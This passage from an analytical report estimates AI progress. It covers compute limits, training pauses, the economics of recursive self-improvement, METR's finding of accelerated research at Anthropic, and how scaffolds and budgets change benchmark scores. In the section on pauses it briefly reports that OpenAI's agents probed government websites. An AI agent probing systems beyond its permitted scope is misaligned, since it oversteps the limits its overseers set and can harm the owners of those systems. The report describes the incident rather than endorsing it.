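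If compute growth fell from 5× to 2.5× a year at the start of 2028, models would reach a horizon of one working year in December 2028 instead of July. The delay is short because METR's trend line would already have reached about 560 hours when the slowdown began. The delay would be longer for a more distant target, or if the RL speed-up ended at the same time.

The size of data centres is also a constraint. Colossus 2, the largest known site, has the computing power of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. If nothing larger opens first, the computing power of the largest site would grow by only about 2.2× a year. A one-gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so the projects already under construction largely determine how much compute will be available at a single site for the next year or two.

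Funding is harder to predict. If the cost of training runs grew 3.5× a year, a $1 billion run would be followed three years later by one costing about $43 billion. Capital spending on AI was already approaching $1 trillion a year in May 2026, and Epoch AI argues that speeding up chip production further would take dramatic changes in the economy.

None of this evidence suggests that growth will stop suddenly. In a study commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI judged that the bottlenecks in compute, power and data up to 2030 can probably be overcome. Globaia reports that METR, in its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. METR changed its view several times during the assessment, which covered only one company.

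### Deliberate pauses

Developers can also choose to slow down. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some RL training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites. By late November, OpenAI had released new versions of Astra and Sol, according to Mowshowitz.

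Pauses this short have little effect on a long trend. If horizons were doubling every 3.6 months and every developer stopped all work for a month, horizons would afterwards be about 18% shorter than without the pause. A pause at one company has a smaller effect, because its competitors continue and its own researchers can still prepare the next run.

Agreed limits could matter more. OpenAI proposes that developers commit not to cross certain levels of perplexity and other measures until they can better understand and monitor their models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that OpenAI has not set a first limit or a date. Anthropic has also called for the industry to pace itself, but it said in its stock-market filing, quoted by Mowshowitz, that this call doesn't describe its own plans for developing or releasing models. A limit on perplexity alone would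 restrain pretraining and leave developers free to keep adding RL and inference compute.

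## Is AI now speeding up its own improvement?

AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before. This speedup doesn't mean that progress will keep accelerating. The estimate depends heavily on unreleased models and on evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public, and the time horizons of public models don't yet show a change in pace.

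### When would the loop sustain itself?

AI companies use their models to write code, run experiments and look for better training methods. Better methods lead to better models, which can then help more with the next round of research. People often call this recursive self-improvement (RSI), but some use the term for any such loop and others only for AI that builds its successor without human help. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when progress would keep getting faster even if a company added no more researchers or chips. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration.

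A feedback loop isn't enough by itself, because research gets harder as the easy improvements run out. Each gain has to raise research effort by more than the next gain costs. Research effort here includes staff, experiments and the computing power for running AI researchers. The condition is a product:

(growth in training efficiency ÷ growth in research effort) × (effort gained per ECI point) × (ECI points gained from efficiency) > 1

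Training efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the ratio of their growth rates to 1. At that ratio, efficiency keeps doubling at the same pace only if research effort doubles too. On Epoch AI's data, multiplying efficiency by 2.72 adds about 6.5 ECI points, so doubling it adds about 4.5. For the feedback loop to sustain itself, a model that scores 4.5 points higher must therefore double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

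Nobody has measured how much one point adds. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, a 4.5-point improvement raises research effort by 48%, about half the increase required for the loop.

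They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and human labour is only one part of research effort. But their conclusion also depends on the yearly gain in efficiency, for which they list estimates from 1.5× (for pretraining small models) to 10× (for all of training). At 10×, the required return falls from 15% to about 7% per point, and the 9% estimate would exceed it. If AI made staff only twice as productive, the return would be about 4%, below even the 7% requirement. Research effort has probably also grown faster than 3× a year recently, which raises the requirement again.

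Another formula in the paper provides a cross-check. The effort gained per ECI point equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI models, multiplied by the percentage increase in copies of the old model that would be worth as much as a one-point improvement. Older estimates imply that this increase is about 15–30%. On those estimates, the loop could sustain itself only if a company spent at least half of its research budget on running models, and no company publishes that share.

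A loop that falls short of the condition still speeds up progress. If each gain leads to a further gain half as large, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, so the pace eventually doubles and stays there, as long as staff and computing power keep growing as before. For the pace to triple, each further gain would have to be two-thirds as large as the one before. The 9% estimate corresponds to a ratio of 0.56, which would eventually make progress 2.3 times as fast. A company could therefore work at twice its old pace for years without a self-sustaining acceleration. But a doubled pace could also be a stage on the way to a self-sustaining acceleration, so METR's estimate alone can't show which is happening.

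### What could weaken the loop?

The loop can be strong for a while and then weaken. For example, AI may speed up only some parts of training, leaving the other parts to limit the whole. If two steps each use half of the compute and AI makes one of them ten times more efficient, the whole process becomes only 1.8 times more efficient. Even if that step needed no compute at all, the total gain would be 2×. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in speeding up the code that runs models, and less in designing new architectures.

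The compute needed for experiments is another possible limit. By one estimate, 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. If every new idea needs a large experiment, a thousand AI researchers will mostly wait for chips. But the limit matters less if they can choose experiments well enough to need fewer. An attempt to measure how far researchers can substitute for compute was inconclusive.

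Better models also bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data to improve the next models. This feedback loop is slower, but it can keep progress accelerating even when AI contributes little to the research itself.

The acceleration could also be limited to areas like mathematics and programming, because the feedback loop only requires models to get better at AI research. Progress on less well-defined work might not speed up, which would fit the large gap between METR's time horizons and the success rates of OpenAI's agents on real research tasks.

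### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its conclusions on 5 November. Its access was unusually broad. According to passages Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and compute, headcounts, code volumes, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. It also interviewed about 15 key staff, though not on the most sensitive topics.

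In METR's main measurement, Anthropic's own version of the ECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). After also considering the internal records and interviews, METR estimates that the current pace is about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

This covers what METR calls well-specified tasks. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary, reports considerable disagreement within the team and says that most, but not all, of those who worked on the project favoured the estimate of about 2×.

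Three unreleased models are an important part of the evidence. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that they finished training between July and October. Estimates made without METR's newest data were lower. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5×, and its later card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7×. According to Infobae, METR says its own figure is higher because it includes the newer models.

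Outsiders can't check most of this. METR wrote a full report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would help competitors go faster too. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

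### Has the pace really doubled?

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 makes it unlikely that random variation explains the whole change in Anthropic's index. But if Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, a return to normal would look like an acceleration. If a typical pace for that earlier period would have been 25% faster, for example, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5.

Reasoning models could account for part of the change, because they improve faster than models without reasoning. Epoch AI also finds that they brought a one-off jump in performance. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, before OpenAI or Anthropic had released a reasoning model, so it mixes the slower trend with the faster one. But that mix can't explain why the line bends in October 2025, well after Anthropic had begun to release reasoning models.

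METR notes that the index covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade, so it might overstate progress on messier work. METR adds that the estimate could instead be too low, because some growth rates have risen further recently and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. The redactions make it hard to judge how large either error might be.

METR's time horizons offer another test. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, horizons doubled every 113 days, or 3.7 months. If a speed-up had begun when Opus 4.5 came out, its horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes would have grown as follows by late November 2026:

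| Speed-up | Horizon doubles every | Horizon after one year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 months | 50 hours |
| 1.3× | 2.9 months | 98 hours |
| 2× | 1.9 months | about 470 hours |
| 3× | 1.2 months | about 4,400 hours |

METR's trend line was at about 44 hours, as expected if progress had not sped up. Epoch AI's public index has also risen steadily, with no acceleration in late 2025. Both series cover all the leading companies, so they might not show a speed-up at Anthropic alone. A straight line fitted to several years of data also can't show a recent acceleration, and the newest models may lie well above it.

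Unreleased models might explain some of the rest. Going from 44 hours to 470 takes 3.4 doublings, or more than six months at the doubled pace. Anthropic's newest internal model finished training in September or October, so the delay before release could account for one or two of those doublings. The others would have to come from errors in the long-task measurements or from a weaker link between the index and time horizons. A speed-up nearer 1.3× would fit the public data better than one of 2×.

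### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace of progress went from 1 to 2, everything else would have raised it only to 1.2, so the additional help from AI would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

This distinction may partly explain why METR and Anthropic seem to contradict each other. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. That is compatible with a pace twice as fast as last year's.

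METR reviewed Anthropic's August report and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI lets it make two years of research progress in one. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already reached that pace.

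METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. The 80% figure is less certain, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. The public part, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but wouldn't explain why it has lasted so long. However, METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

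That argument works better against a single breakthrough than against greater spending, because a company can increase its spending every month. Training compute is also only part of a research budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If Anthropic did something similar, part of the contribution METR attributes to AI came from running many more copies, and only the rest from better models. Both count as AI speeding up research. But running more copies requires buying more chips or taking them from other work, and a share of a budget can't keep growing that fast for long.

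Staff surveys do little to separate these effects. Anthropic employees who used its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these quick polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

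Even if the 12-fold figure were right, it wouldn't make the company 12 times as fast. If half the time needed to develop a new model is spent on experiments and training runs that AI can't shorten, making everything else 12 times faster would make development only 1.8 times as fast overall. That is close to METR's estimate for the whole company.

Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents. Kwa, who led METR's original time-horizon paper, argues that this plausibly means researchers are more than twice as productive. If half of their work was not coding, and each piece of code still required as much of that other work, their code output could at most have doubled. The eightfold rise suggests that they now use code in place of other work.

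Kwa notes that others at METR disagree. Easier coding may let people try many more ideas without finding good ones more often. Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, according to The Decoder.

More direct evidence on research ability is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic test in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, against 50% for Claude models from 2025. Models also beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on some optimisation problems, but often failed at complex debugging. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists their research, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

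### What would a faster pace mean for the doubling time?

Doubling the pace of progress halves the doubling time. If the doubling time dropped in late November 2026 from 3.6 months, METR's latest estimate, to 1.8 months, models would reach 200-hour tasks in March 2027 instead of July. They would reach 2,000-hour tasks, equal to a working year, in September 2027 instead of July 2028.

If the acceleration were self-sustaining, the doubling time would keep shrinking. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Models would then reach 2,000-hour horizons around March 2028, later than if the pace doubled immediately. But by then horizons would be doubling every two months, and the doubling time would still be shrinking. For the first year or so, a one-time speed-up could therefore look more dramatic than the start of a self-sustaining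 one.

### Forecasts of automated research

Forecasts differ partly because people are predicting different events:

| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters, August 2025 | 8% chance that effective compute grows three times as fast by 2029 |
| AI forecasting experts, August 2025 | 20% chance of the same |
| Jack Clark of Anthropic, May 2026 | 60% chance of AI that could build its own successor by the end of 2028 |
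| OpenAI, 2026 | Aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 |
| Benjamin Todd, November 2026 | Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027; near-full automation plausible by the end of that year |

The August 2025 figures come from METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute that surveyed only eight experts and ten superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). Their forecasts now look somewhat low, because just over a year later METR considers a threefold pace plausible at Anthropic. But METR's estimate concerns one company's progress on well-specified tasks, while the forecasts were about effective compute.

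Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team also hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15× to 1.3× this year. Mowshowitz considers METR's finding several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, and says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

That extrapolation assumes that the last parts of research are no harder to automate than the first. Todd's dates, which extrapolate from Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads, have the same weakness. AI can take over the routine part of research while people still choose the questions and spot flawed results. METR's NanoGPT test, in which agents gained little from large budgets, suggests that the work left to people can be difficult to automate.

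Sceptics can also point to limits on compute, including the slowdown that some forecasters expected once RL took up more of it. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted such a slowdown but still gave a median of about three years until artificial general intelligence (AGI). METR found no clear bottleneck at Anthropic, but it has little confidence in that finding, which covers only the next 12 months and so does not rule out a bottleneck in 2028.

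Anthropic's position may have moved since August. McCandlish promised a company analysis within weeks of METR's report, and on 24 November Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) listed a TechCrunch headline saying that Anthropic considered itself "very close to RSI capability". The slope of Anthropic's index in 2027 will be better evidence than that label of whether the loop sustains itself. The slope should level off, perhaps near twice its old value, if the loop is below the threshold, but if the loop is above it, the slope should keep rising even when Anthropic isn't adding staff or chips any faster.

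## How much more can an existing model do with better elicitation?

Better elicitation can still greatly improve an existing model's results, mostly when the original setup lacked something the model relied on. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of puzzle games with one scaffold and 99.9% with another. But METR found no clear gain when it replaced its plain scaffolds with the more elaborate ones AI companies offer programmers. Once a model has memory, basic tools and room to reason, extra attempts and larger budgets can be expensive and help mainly on tasks it can already do some of the time.

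### How many months is a gain worth?

If better elicitation makes a model's time horizon *g* times longer, the model has gained log<sub>2</sub>(*g*) doublings. Multiplying by the doubling time gives the months of progress that the gain is worth:

| Horizon gain | Doublings | At 3.6 months per doubling | At 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 0.58 | 2.1 months | 4.1 months |
| 2× | 1 | 3.6 months | 7 months |
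| 4× | 2 | 7.2 months | 14 months |
| 10× | 3.3 | 12 months | 23 months |

Most elicitation studies report a change in score, not in horizon. METR's curve gives a rough conversion if the new setup multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, *r*, at all task lengths. The gain in doublings is then ln(*r*)/*β*, where *β* is the slope of the curve. The slope was about 0.41 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.56 for GPT-5, so 0.5 is a reasonable middle value. With that slope, going from 50% to 60% success multiplies the odds by 1.5 and adds about 0.8 doublings, or about three months of progress at the latest pace.

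This conversion into months works only for success rates on tasks like METR's, so it can't be applied to a ten-point gain on a multiple-choice test or in a game.

### Compute-equivalent gain

An older way to compare techniques is to convert their gains into training compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines a technique's compute-equivalent gain as *C′*/*C*, where *C* is the compute used to train the model and *C′* is the compute needed to train a model that performs equally well without the technique.

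The estimate for written reasoning uses PaLM, a family of Google models from 2022. On two sets of mathematics problems, step-by-step prompting raised the score of the version with 62 billion parameters (adjustable weights) more than switching to the 540-billion version did. Google trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger version took about nine times as much compute to train, in proportion to its size. On those problems, step-by-step prompting was therefore equivalent to at least a ninefold increase in training compute.

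Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and calculated the gains from results in other papers. Most of the techniques they studied had a gain above 5, and many were above 20:

| Technique | Kind of test | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Many benchmarks | More than 9 | Up to 10× |
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Facts, mathematics and dates | More than 20 | Unchanged |
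| An agent that searches through possible solutions | Programming | More than 10 | About 80× |
| A checker that picks from 100 answers | Mathematics word problems | More than 26 | About 200× |

When these techniques needed fine-tuning, it typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run, so the paper argued that many people besides the original developer could make a model more capable.

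Since effective compute has grown 10× to 30× a year, a compute-equivalent gain of 5 equals roughly six to eight months of progress, and a gain of 20 equals 11 to 16 months. Those figures apply only to the kind of test on which researchers measured the gain, whereas more pretraining compute tends to help with many kinds of task. The model that learned to use tools beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, on factual questions. But it hardly improved at translation, even though it had a translation tool.

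The measure also doesn't work when a model can't do the task at all without the technique. For example, a bare language model can't run a chemistry experiment, so no amount of extra pretraining compute is sensibly comparable to the technique. All these figures come from models released before 2024, which had much less training for reasoning and tool use than later models.

### Prompts and written reasoning

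The simplest form of elicitation is to change the text the model receives, such as by adding a few solved examples to show what kind of answer the user wants. In Davidson and colleagues' review, adding examples improved performance on one collection of language tests as much as a more than 26-fold increase in training compute would, but the equivalent increase was only about twofold on a test of everyday physics.

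A model does a limited amount of computation before it writes each token, so it struggles with problems that need many steps in a row. Asking it to write out the intermediate steps helps because it can then use each result in the next step.

Ordinary post-training now teaches reasoning models to do this without a special prompt, but the prompt still matters when testers switch the reasoning off. In December 2025, Redwood Research measured how well models solve easy mathematics problems when they have to answer immediately. Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 3.5 minutes, meaning it solved half of the problems that would take that long for a typical entrant in the AIME, an American school mathematics contest.

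That horizon is far below the more than five hours the same model reached on METR's software tasks, but we can't credit most of the difference to written reasoning, because the tasks were different and the Redwood test allowed no tools and relied on Opus 4.5's own estimates of how long humans would take. The result is better evidence that a model with no space to write can handle only quite short problems than it is of how much written reasoning adds.

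Academic papers that evaluate language models often don't say whether reasoning was on or off. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined such papers and found that only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed this setting. A reader who sees that a model failed at medical diagnosis, for example, often can't tell whether the researchers had let it reason first.

### OpenAI's post-training against METR's scaffolds

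METR (2024) ran an early experiment to measure how much its own engineers could improve a finished model. It used 195 fairly easy agent tasks, including fixing servers, answering questions using the web and writing simple programs. All the GPT-4 versions METR tested came from the same pretraining run, so differences between them reflected work done after pretraining.

With METR's simplest scaffold, the raw pretrained model completed about 5% of the tasks. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had post-trained, completed about 30%. That improvement was comparable to the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

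METR then kept the June 2023 model and improved the scaffold. It added tools for browsing, editing files and looking at images, and made the agent more robust. In the most elaborate version, the model proposed eight possible actions at each step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them. The success rate rose to 38%, but the increase wasn't statistically significant.

If these tasks followed METR's later curve with a slope of 0.5, raising the score from 30% to 38% would make the horizon about 1.6 times longer, equivalent to around five months of progress at the pace of the time. This conversion is very rough, but it shows that even a modest gain in score can matter.

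METR probably overestimated the effect of post-training somewhat, because it spent only a day or two finding a good prompt for the raw model. It may have underestimated what scaffolds could do, because it tried only a limited set of techniques and couldn't change the model's weights directly. It also found that two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than its own simplest one, so a bad scaffold could lower measured performance by more than METR's best one raised it.

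### Two scores for the same model

Results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar two-dimensional games, are a more recent example of how much of a model's ability a scaffold can hide. The games come with no instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal themselves. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people.

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why its GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on these games. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and brief notes about them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The scaffold also started deleting the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

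OpenAI changed both settings so that Sol kept its private reasoning and the older conversation was summarized, a method called compaction, instead of deleted. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in showing that its model was better than the official score. However, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, later ran GPT-6 Astra on its non-public games with a similar setup and found an even larger difference. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two scaffolds. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the Provider Adapter preserves its private reasoning and compacts long conversations:

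| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |

Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. It was also cheaper to run in the Provider Adapter, because it could remember its plans instead of repeatedly rebuilding them. When Astra solved the same game at the same reasoning level in both setups, the Provider Adapter run was about 3.7 times faster.

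In the Standard harness, Astra did worse with a little reasoning than with none. ARC Prize doesn't give a reason, but it may be because a model without private reasoning puts more of its thinking into the notes it can keep.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that some press reports, including an earlier article on the same site, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Astra therefore scored 55 percentage points higher than Sol in the same harness, and changing the harness added another 37.

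The split would look different if the scaffold change were counted first, because part of Astra's gain over Sol in the Standard harness may have come from writing better notes. ARC Prize singles out the precision and density of Astra's notes, which used a shorthand the model invented. Good notes presumably matter less with the Provider Adapter.

ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fairer comparison between companies and thinks a future general intelligence should be able to manage with it. The Provider Adapter result is more informative about what Astra can do, because users get those memory features too. We can't tell from these games whether another scaffold would do better still, because a score of 99.9% leaves almost no room for improvement.

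### Claude Code and Codex against plain scaffolds

METR's time horizons could be too low if its scaffolds were much worse than commercial ones. METR (2026) tested this in February with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which each company had optimised for its own models.

METR's usual scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, are fairly simple. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Triframe adds an adviser that suggests a strategy, several copies of the model that propose actions, and others that rate the proposals. Codex is a simple loop like ReAct with a better file editor. Claude Code can also start additional agents to search through code or plan the next steps. Codex and Claude Code both use much longer prompts than METR does and encourage the model to keep a to-do list.

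METR compared the horizons by repeatedly resampling its results:

| Model | Commercial scaffold | METR's scaffold | Share of samples in which the commercial scaffold did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | ReAct | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Codex | Triframe | 14.5% |

The result for Opus 4.5 is almost exactly what one would expect if the scaffolds were equally good. GPT-5 probably did slightly worse with Codex, though neither difference was statistically significant. METR had seen no major improvement in earlier tests with other models either.

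Some of the agents' mistakes came from the way people normally use these products. GPT-5 in Codex often ended with an offer to do more work, although there was no user to accept it. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. In several other runs, it used most of its limited queries on a script that didn't print the answers.

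Claude Code and Codex may still be better than plain scaffolds for a programmer who checks in and corrects the agent, which is how most people use them. METR's test doesn't rule this out, and they could also be modestly better on METR's own tasks. METR (2026) stresses that its time horizons aren't precise. Comparing two scaffolds on the same tasks removes some of this uncertainty, but the test could still have missed a 1.5× gain.

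METR's researcher thought it plausible that a dedicated version of GPT-5 for Codex would also have done better, but doubted that it would more than double the time horizon. If that is right, the unmeasured gain was equivalent to at most 3.6 months of progress at the latest pace.

### Why memory helped more than to-do lists

The two results are consistent if scaffolds help mainly by supplying something essential that a model lacks. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and the original ARC-AGI-3 setup removed that reasoning. METR's plain scaffolds already let models run commands, see the results and correct their mistakes, so adding a to-do list does little for a model that can already plan.

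Developers also train models to do what scaffolds once did. Reasoning models work through problems step by step without being told to, and models have learned to call tools in a standard format. When Davidson and colleagues repeated their estimate for written reasoning with newer models, prompting produced smaller gains. A scaffold that was useful last year may therefore only repeat what this year's model does by itself, or make it perform worse.

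The best scaffold also depends on the model. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe. Testers who use the same scaffold for every model can therefore underestimate some of them without noticing, even if the scaffold is good on average.

### Many attempts

A model's outputs vary, so running it several times can turn an occasional success into a reliable one. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

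pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. To benefit from this, a person or a computer has to recognise the right answer. For software, running the tests may be enough, and a computer can check a formal proof. An essay or a research plan has no such test, so ten drafts may be little better than one.

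Another model can do the checking, though less reliably. In a mathematics experiment that Davidson and colleagues review, Cobbe and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a model on its own attempts at 7,500 problems to predict which solutions were correct. The original model then wrote 100 solutions to each new problem, and the researchers submitted the one that the checker rated highest. Writing and rating all 100 took about 200 times as much computation as writing one solution.

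Repeated attempts don't help on tasks the model always fails. METR reports that, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the best attempt were always chosen, GPT-5 would have completed about two-thirds of these tasks instead of half.

That doubles the odds of success. At GPT-5's slope of 0.56, it corresponds to a horizon about 2.3 times longer, or more than four months of progress at the latest pace. METR ran each task only a handful of times, so GPT-5 might solve some of the tasks it always failed if it had a hundred attempts. But for most real work, nobody has a perfect way to choose the best attempt.

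### Five Erdős problems

Unsolved mathematics problems are a good test of how much repeated attempts and larger budgets help, because a computer can check the answers and the model can't have memorised them. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. Bloom selected them for interest and difficulty from 652 unsolved problems on the website he runs. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can verify.

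Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models, each given one attempt per problem with up to $300 of model use and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none.

Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, mostly to see whether it could solve more of the problems. It used larger budgets and varied the agent's setup. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at least once:

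| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All four runs that solved the last three problems cost more than $300, so the standard budget would have cut them off. Astra solved the first two problems every time. In this small sample, the larger budget seems to have mattered more than repeated attempts, although problems 548 and 571 needed both the budget and some luck. Epoch AI changed several things at once, so its results can't cleanly separate the effects.

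The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000. The three additional solutions therefore cost about $200,000, or $67,000 each. The successful runs were cheap, but most of the money went on 172 failed attempts at the other problems.

Astra may still be able to solve some of the remaining 63 problems despite those failures. If it had a 10% chance of solving a particular problem, all three attempts would fail 73% of the time. More attempts would probably produce a few more solutions, but three per problem are too few to estimate how many Astra could eventually solve.

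Besides mathematical ability, the benchmark requires writing proofs in Lean, which can be very long. When an OpenAI model resolved an Erdős conjecture about distances between points, its written proof was 18 pages long, but a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines of code. Most of those lines proved an earlier result that the written version could cite. A model might find the right argument for one of the 68 problems and still fail because it can't finish the Lean version within the budget.

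By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI, which released more than 700 proofs at once. The two solutions from one run were therefore a poor guide to what AI systems could soon achieve on these problems. But Astra might not have been able to solve 17 even with better elicitation, because OpenAI may have used a stronger model and a far larger budget.

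### When a larger budget stops helping

A larger token budget helps only if a model is still making progress when its budget runs out. In METR's 2024 experiment, success rates had levelled off by 500,000 tokens per task. Two years later, METR suspected that Claude Code needed more than the 8 million tokens Opus 4.5 had been given, so it raised the limit to 32 million, but the preliminary time-horizon estimate barely changed.

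ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores also typically level off as models think for longer. The Erdős problems are different because a proof can require a very long search, and the computer gives the model exact feedback on whether each part is valid.

METR's test of agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model faster, suggests why a larger budget might not help. METR compares the work to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the lower branches picks those apples quickly and cheaply, but more time doesn't help it reach higher. A second run won't double the harvest, because the first has already picked those branches bare. A person works more slowly but can reach more of the tree.

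This would explain why agents often beat people on small budgets and fall behind on large ones. METR expects a more efficient scaffold to cut the cost of its runs a lot, but thinks it unlikely to raise the best speed the agents reach. METR gave its agents continuous access to four sets of graphics processors, and running experiments made up around 70–90% of the cost of most runs.

Long searches can also produce apparent gains that are only noise. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both seemed to make progress, but when METR retested their final programs, the programs were no faster than the original. Training times vary from run to run, so an agent that keeps the best of many results will eventually keep a lucky one. People who try many scaffolds on a small benchmark and report the best score can be misled in the same way.

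### Scaffolds that models write themselves

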